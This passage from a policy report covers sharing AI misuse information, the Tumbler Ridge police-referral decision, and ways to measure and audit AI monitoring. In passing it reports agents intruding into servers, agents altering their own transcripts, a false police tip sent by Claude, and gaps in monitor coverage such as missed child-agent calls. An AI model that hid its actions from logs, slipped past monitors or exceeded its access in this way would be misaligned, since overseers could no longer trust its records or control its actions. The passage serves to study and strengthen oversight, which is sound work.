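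The law limits voluntary sharing. Under the GDPR, a company needs a lawful reason to give personal data to another company, and its contracts may promise customers confidentiality. Competitors that exchange commercial information or agree to refuse the same customers also risk antitrust claims. A 2015 US law protected companies that shared technical signs of cyberattacks, though Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025. Congress wrote that law to address computer intrusions, so it may not protect a company that shares a list of accounts used to ask about pathogens.

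### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum runs the main formal channel between American developers. Its members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The forum's issue brief of May 12, 2026 lists three kinds of information that it covers:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
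- threats to models, including the people who try to break into or manipulate them and the technical traces they leave
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act autonomously

Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their misuse monitors, testing models and planning for incidents. These limits are meant to protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law.

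The narrow scope helps members find what they need, but it seems to exclude much ordinary misuse. A romance scammer who uses ChatGPT to write messages is not attacking the model, and the messages require no dangerous capability. The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police does not clearly fit any of the three categories either.

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the forum to share information about distillation, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). It cites US officials' estimate that unauthorised copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in lost profits, so the three had a strong commercial reason to cooperate. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, welcomed the effort but argued that further sharing would need more explicit government oversight.

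The forum reports that its first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. Its brief contains no figures on how many warnings members exchanged or how many attacks they stopped as a result.

### Whether voluntary channels suit near misses

The forum also applies its argument for narrow reporting duties to near misses. It accepts that these and other "precursor events" can matter for safety, but thinks voluntary channels are generally better at revealing them. It argues that a broad legal duty would make serious cases harder to pick out among minor ones, and that companies share less when they expect to be penalized, sued or put at a competitive disadvantage. The forum has a stake in this argument, since it runs a voluntary channel and, according to its slides for the NIST workshop, has no role in mandatory reporting.

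Sean McGregor, founder of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, began work on it in 2018 and hoped that companies and governments would voluntarily contribute their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) reports that this has not happened as he had hoped, and mainly blames liability for companies' reluctance. During discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents, a plaintiff's lawyers can demand the company's own account of what went wrong. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

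The forum's channel is closed to the public, so companies may use it more freely than McGregor's database. But keeping a document secret among members does not by itself protect it from legal discovery, and if a company shares it with five others, a court might order any of the six to produce it.

The effect of liability depends on the kind of near miss. A company that discovers a new jailbreak can describe it without admitting much fault, and rivals can share their own discoveries in return. But if an agent enters a stranger's server because staff left a test connected to the internet, a written account of the cause could help the server's owner sue. The forum's position is therefore convincing for the jailbreak but much weaker for the intrusion.

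Companies sometimes disclose embarrassing events voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, disclosed both its models' intrusions and the false police tip. But under a purely voluntary system, outsiders can't tell whether a company has had no near misses or has kept them to itself. A narrow reporting duty modelled on NIS2 would help.

McGregor's own, more cautious advice is that companies should collect incidents internally and have their lawyers help turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This would make each company's products safer, but other companies could still repeat its mistakes. McGregor thinks governments should begin with AI security incidents, because security specialists have established ways to share them and companies are less likely to object. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the main terms and seek a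 way to establish federal incident reporting.

### Exchanges with the US government

The American government has started several exchanges, nearly all designed for cybersecurity, that could receive information from AI companies. In January 2025, CISA (2025), the federal cybersecurity agency, published voluntary procedures for sharing AI-related security incidents and vulnerabilities with it and its partners. The procedures also explain what legal protections apply and what the agency does with the information.

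Later that year the White House ordered a dedicated AI Information-Sharing and Analysis Center. The center was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" in February 2026, and the official in charge knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

Executive Order 14409 added a clearinghouse led by the Treasury, to be formed within 30 days. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* explains that the clearinghouse's members coordinate searches for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes. If Claude found a flaw in hospital software, the clearinghouse would be a natural place to report it. It would be less useful for warning other companies about the customer who had asked Claude to look for the flaw.

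Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, describes another body that the agency set up in July to share information about threats to power, water and similar services. It replaced a council whose members had valued the liability protection it gave them. The new charter omits that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, so companies have the same fear of lawsuits that McGregor describes.

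### The Tumbler Ridge case

When a user may be about to hurt someone, sharing information with other AI companies helps little, and the provider has to decide whether to call the police. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before taking her own life, according to DW. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

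O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described in a letter to Canada's AI minister how the company handled the ChatGPT account of a school shooter in Canada. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) confirms that the company considered a referral at the time.

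In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, quotes the threshold in OpenAI's policy as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". According to the firm, about a dozen employees reviewed the account, and some wanted to contact the police, but company leaders decided against it. O'Leary's letter does not mention any disagreement.

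Despite the ban, the attacker used ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users had missed. The company discovered the account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the RCMP, Canada's national police, confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them after the attack.

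OpenAI has since said it would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and OpenAI can judge a danger to be imminent without the user having to mention a target, a weapon and a time. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and regular checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still requires an "imminent and credible risk", so the main change is what evidence can meet that standard.

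O'Leary wrote that OpenAI began revising its criteria several months before the letter, which suggests the work started before the attack. If staff had applied the looser criteria to accounts already banned for violence, they might have referred this account in time. A company that lowers its threshold should therefore recheck recent bans as well as new alerts.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". In September, witnesses to the attack announced 30 new lawsuits, which Eby blamed on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

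The province filed its own suit in a federal court in San Francisco on September 21. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's allegation that OpenAI's reviewers recommended a referral and company leaders refused. OpenAI had already asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims, partly because many witnesses and records are in British Columbia. The province answered that OpenAI made its decision in the United States. No court had tested the allegations when Weichel reported on the suit.

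These cases could help settle whether a chatbot's developer has any duty to warn. Since 1976, California has required psychotherapists to take reasonable care to protect people their patients seriously threaten. But OpenAI's reviewers, unlike therapists, usually have only text from someone they don't know.

The province claims that one phone call could have prevented the attack. Outsiders can't judge this, because OpenAI has not released the chats and refused the province's request for them. They would also need to know how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025, and how many of those users went on to hurt anyone. A case can look obvious after an attack even if reviewers had seen hundreds like it that led to no violence.

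### How certain a company should be

A simple rule is to refer a user when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

p × s × V > (1 − p) × h

Here p is the probability that the user will attack someone, s is the chance that the police can prevent it, V is the harm an attack would cause, and h is the harm of reporting someone innocent. Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary police visit, and the police would prevent one attack in five. The company should then refer anyone whose probability of attacking is above about one in 200. For users at that threshold, it would send the police to about 200 innocent people for every real attacker.

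If a mistaken referral could lead to weeks in jail, h might be ten times as large, and the threshold would rise to about one in 20. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how local police and courts treat suspects. According to Edelson, OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. People with violent thoughts might also stop discussing them with a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

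The formula treats each case separately, but officers have limited time, so many weak referrals could lower s for every referral. A lower threshold also does little good if the company's own reviewers don't read the chat until after the attack. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with disturbing messages.

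Requiring imminent danger before notifying the authorities suits a threatened shooting better than a biological weapon, which may take months to prepare. *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”* (이, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT had received hundreds of questions about biological weapons and poisons since the summer of 2025. Some of its answers were reportedly detailed enough to follow with high-school knowledge. OpenAI suspended the users but did not notify the authorities. Many of them may have been curious or writing fiction, but waiting for signs of imminent danger could leave investigators very little time to find any who were planning an attack.

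Companies also have options short of calling the police. OpenAI may notify parents when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress, and in April it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. These options reduce the harm of a false alarm, though a notified relative could be the intended victim.

### What the referral figures reveal

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. Without this information, it is impossible to tell whether the looser criteria increased referrals or how many of the people referred were dangerous.

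OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports in support. One concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son, so he must have been arrested in June, before the quarter OpenAI was describing.

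The farmer's lawyer says his client is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were left out, investigators could not see whether he was making plans, responding to the chatbot's suggestions or taking part in a story. A provider that refers someone to the police should send enough of the conversation to show which. US federal law lets communications providers disclose messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but lawyers debate how far it applies to chatbots.

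Referrals are separate from requests that governments send to OpenAI, for which the company publishes more detail. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and an earlier OpenAI report give these totals:

| Requests from governments | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For account details but not content | 224 | 620 |
| For content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 10 | 28 |

In the earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. Comparable figures for referrals would show how many the police investigated and how many people they cleared.

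OpenAI has promised a community safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing either number. Both would cover only the people it referred. To estimate how many warnings it misses, OpenAI would also have to check what happened after a sample of the cases its reviewers decided not to refer, and it would need police help to do that.

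## Using logs as evidence of compliance

OpenAI's total of more than 200 referrals doesn't measure how well the company handled misuse. Every monitoring record has this weakness. For example, a list of 5,000 banned accounts would not show a regulator anything about the misuse a developer failed to notice.

According to the law firm Cooley (2026), regulators are increasingly asking companies not only for written risk policies but also for evidence that those policies work in practice.

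### From a rule to a record

A law or a company's own safety framework commits the company to a claim, such as "we detect serious misuse of our models". Nobody can test this claim until the company chooses a measure and a result that would count as failure. The measure determines which records the company must keep for an outsider to check.

Suppose Larkfield promises a hospital group that it will detect any agent that strays beyond the systems a customer has named. It could stage 200 runs a month in which an agent does this, count how many its monitor flags within five minutes, and treat anything below 90% as a failure. An auditor would need the staged runs, their start times, the version of the monitor and every score. A list of alerts would not be enough, because it would omit the runs the monitor missed.

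| Claim | Measures | Records an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| The company detects misuse | Recall on planted test cases; share of traffic covered | The test cases, the monitor's score for each, and an independent count of all traffic |
| It handles incidents in time | Time to detection, review and fix; review backlog | Times of each event, alert, review and action, including alerts still open |
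| Its safeguards improve after a failure | Recall before and after the fix; repeat offences | Both versions of the safeguard, the test results, and links between banned and new accounts |

Companies mostly choose these measures themselves. Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that they had no standards to judge monitoring against and often no reliable set of correct answers. Logs scattered across several systems made the work harder.

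Many of the published figures are about how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor the AI agents they use internally. The same measures are suitable for monitoring customers, but the results could differ because a malicious customer behaves differently from a malfunctioning agent.

### Measuring detection

The most direct way to test a monitor is to plant cases whose correct answers the tester already knows. If the monitor flags 90 of 100 planted cases that it should flag, its measured recall is 90%, and its true recall on cases of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%.

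A flag only helps if it leads to action. A company's filters may discard it, or a reviewer may misjudge it. The share of misuse that the whole process catches is:

end-to-end recall = coverage × flagged × kept × recognised

Each term is a share of the cases left after the previous step. Suppose a company monitors 95% of harmful runs, flags 90% of those, keeps 70% of the flagged runs after filtering, and has reviewers who recognise 80% of the harmful runs they read. It catches about 48% of all harmful runs, though it could truthfully advertise a monitor with 90% recall.

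GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies publish the share of planted attacks that reach human review and the share that reviewers then escalate. These figures are scarce. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80% for its monitors. But the company has not extensively tested the later steps, in which software summarises flagged transcripts and people review them, and it sometimes changes its filters without checking how many cases the new filters miss.

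Other industries already test people this way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, gives two American examples. Airport security staff see images of fictitious weapons among real luggage X-rays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the tester knows.

Planted tests probably make detection look better than it is. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Planted cases also cover only the kinds of misuse that somebody thought to plant. A company that writes its own cases could unintentionally write the ones its monitor handles best, so it is better for an outsider to write them after the company has stopped adjusting the monitor.

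Coverage depends on what the company counts as its traffic. OpenAI reported that its monitors missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic. Yet according to Charnock and colleagues, the monitors that read its models' written reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI later extended its monitoring to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools. An auditor can look for unmonitored runs by comparing the monitor's count of runs with a count from another system, such as billing or the servers that run the model. The company should also report coverage separately for its most dangerous uses, because an average can hide a small unmonitored category.

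Records may be incomplete or inaccurate in ways that a hash chain would not reveal. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face intrusion and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, the agents had used techniques that made the record differ from what the agents had done.

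### Measuring response time

Pistillo and colleagues divide the response to an incident into three delays: from the event to the flag, from the flag to review, and from review to a fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. If OpenAI had published only its time to detection, it would have left out about nine-tenths of the total delay.

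Averages can also mislead if they leave out unfinished cases. Suppose a company receives 1,000 alerts, closes 900 of them in an hour each, and has not reviewed the other 100 after a month. Its average review time for closed alerts is one hour. A fairer report would include the unreviewed alerts, their ages, and how long the company took to review 95% of all alerts.

The size of the backlog depends on what counts as a review. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its internal agents a week. AI systems filter and summarise them, and people read about 50. Anthropic says that reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, but an outsider can't interpret that figure without knowing how many serious cases the filters discarded. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the flags that AI resolves alone separately from those that people review.

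A sudden surge of flags could also overwhelm reviewers. If one incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human review, a team that read 50 a week would take almost two years to finish. A company would presumably move more staff to the work in an emergency, but outsiders can't tell how many it could find. The company could test its capacity with a drill, by planting several hundred alerts in one afternoon and timing the response.

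Automation may shorten the queue. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of January 2027 for a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of the company's products. Anthropic would then need to test both the monitor and the automated investigator with planted cases, because closing cases quickly would improve every measure of speed even if the cases were closed wrongly.

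### Measuring improvement after a failure

After a failure, a company can show that it changed something more easily than it can show that the change helped. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) proposed adding a practice to NIST's draft, under which developers would study the misuse they caught, the misuse they initially missed, and why their safeguards failed, then close the gaps.

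Engineers can test a fix on three sets of cases. They can rerun the original failure to check that they repaired the known fault, but passing this test alone is weak evidence of a general fix. They can try new variations on the failure, written by someone who did not work on the fix, to check whether the repair extends beyond the original case. They can also run ordinary traffic to measure how many more honest users the new safeguard interrupts.

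A company could also measure what share of the people it bans return within, say, 90 days. But it can count only the returning users it recognises, and OpenAI did not find the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account until after the attack. A falling rate could mean that bans work better or that the company has become worse at linking accounts. Staff could tell which by opening test accounts that imitate returning users and counting how many the system catches.

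Between April 20 and September 11, 2026, Anthropic ran bug bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. It also built an automated system for red-teaming the classifiers, or attacking them to find weaknesses. The bounty participants and the automated system worked on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, giving 24 combinations. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

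This is good evidence that Anthropic can now test a classifier quickly and at least as hard as its bounty hunters did. An engineer could have results from serious attacks within about two days of changing a classifier, so the company could check every update, not just major releases.

However, the comparison measures the attackers, and the published summary does not show whether each generation of classifier was harder to beat than the last. To show that, Anthropic would need to publish how far the same attacker got against the old and new versions. Eight questions is also a small sample. If an attacker succeeded on six of them against the old classifier and two against the new one, chance alone could produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

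The summary also omits how much computing power the automated system used and whether it had more information about the classifiers than the human participants did. NIST recommends that developers document each red team's goal, expertise, resources, level of access and time. An outsider could use those details to judge how closely the test resembled a real attack. Anthropic says it plans to publish a fuller account.

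### What a clean sample proves

Planted cases test how well a monitor recognises known kinds of misuse, but they do not show how much misuse there is. Experts can estimate that by reading runs chosen at random, regardless of their scores.

Suppose the experts read n runs and find no misuse. If the true rate is p, the probability of a clean sample is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. For large samples, that is about:

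p = 3/n

If a sample of 100,000 runs contains no harmful ones, the upper limit on the rate of harmful runs is therefore three in 100,000. For a provider with 10 million runs a day, that still allows up to 300 harmful runs daily. If the true number were 100 a day, a sample of this size would contain one harmful run on average, and about 37% of such samples would contain none.

Larger samples soon become impractical. At ten minutes a run, eight people would need about a year to read 100,000 runs. Lowering the limit to ten harmful runs a day would require reading three million, which would take one person about 250 years. A provider could have an AI judge read the runs, but if the judge recognised only half of the harmful ones and found none in a sample of 100,000, the limit would be 600 a day instead of 300.

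It is more efficient to sample heavily where misuse is most dangerous, such as among runs about virology or breaking into computers, and lightly elsewhere. The provider must then report a separate limit for each group. No sample can cover traffic under zero data retention, and experts who read individual runs will miss misuse that is visible only across several accounts.

Companies should publish the sample size alongside a clean result. Anthropic, for example, reports in its roadmap that it checked a sample of the data it uses in later stages of training for conflicts with its written principles for Claude. It found no conflicts that its existing reviews had missed, and a later check on another sample flagged nothing. The roadmap gives no sample sizes, so readers can't calculate what rate of problems the results rule out.

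### Estimating what two detectors missed

A company with two detectors can use the overlap between the cases they flag to estimate how many cases both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They mark and release one catch, then check how many fish in a second catch carry the mark.

Suppose detector A finds 80 confirmed cases of misuse, detector B finds 60, and 40 cases are on both lists. B found 40 of A's 80 cases, which suggests that B finds about half of all cases. If B's 60 cases are half of the total, the total is 120:

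estimated total = (80 × 60) / 40 = 120

The two detectors found 100 different cases between them (80 + 60 − 40), so they missed an estimated 20.

This estimate depends on the detectors being independent, meaning that A finding a case makes B no more or less likely to find it. Real detectors often miss the same kinds of misuse. Both may recognise crude requests for malware but miss a patient attacker who writes like a security tester. The overlap is then larger than it would be by chance, and because we divide by the overlap, the estimated total is too low.

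For example, there might be another 80 cases that neither detector could recognise. The lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 120, but the true total would be 200. The detectors would have missed 100 cases, five times the estimated 20.

In the extreme case, one detector finds everything the other does. GovAI points out that OpenAI's monitor flagged all the internal transcripts that employees had independently reported. Under the formula, this would mean the monitor had missed nothing. But if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, the result is weak evidence about subtle cases.

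The method works better when the two lists come from different kinds of evidence. A provider could compare its monitor's cases with reports from victims, warnings from other developers, or attacks that the police traced to its model. These sources do not depend on how suspicious a conversation looked. Victims' reports still leave out attacks that nobody noticed, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

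### Who checks the evidence

A company's internal auditors know its systems and can often read records that outsiders can't. They should not be the people who built the monitors, and they need to be able to report bad results to the board, but even then they work for the company they are auditing. One NIST workshop participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures.

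Outside evaluators can find faults that insiders overlooked. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found, among other problems, that it missed every call made by child agents. At Larkfield, the same fault would have hidden the agent that contacted the two extra clinics.

Such visits take a lot of work. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation but stayed for six. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and their AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000. They could not question the model involved, and they relied for much of the analysis on AI agents that were often unreliable.

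The findings of a single visit also go out of date as the company changes its monitors. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with public reports at least every three months. Evaluators would examine coverage, accuracy and how the company handles flags, with the same access as employees who do similar work. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting evaluators on similar terms.

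The terms of publication matter as much as access. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer remove sensitive details from a report, but not findings that merely embarrass it, and they want the evaluator to say whether the removals affect the conclusions. They also mention contracts that let a developer withdraw before publication. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the published reports would then be mostly favourable. Developers have some reason to be nervous, since a US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

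Evaluators who test the monitoring of customers also have to deal with logs that contain private conversations. They can largely avoid this problem by using planted cases, which are invented conversations that they send through the live system and follow through the monitor, the filters and the review queue without following any others. Random samples are harder to check because somebody has to read real users' text.

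Illinois was the first US state to make outside checks compulsory, under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law, explains any failures, and recommends improvements. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that developers must provide all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish.

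The state may see less than the auditor. Developers must send the authorities a redacted report and keep the full version, but DLA Piper (2026) found no provision explicitly entitling any state body to read the full version. An official who doubted a favourable audit might therefore need a court order to examine the evidence behind it.

The audit also depends on what the developer promised, because Illinois, like California, lets developers write much of their own safety framework. A developer that promises only that it "monitors for misuse" could satisfy an auditor with almost any working monitor. An auditor can test whether the company meets a more specific promise, such as catching 80% of the cases an outsider plants and reviewing them within an hour.
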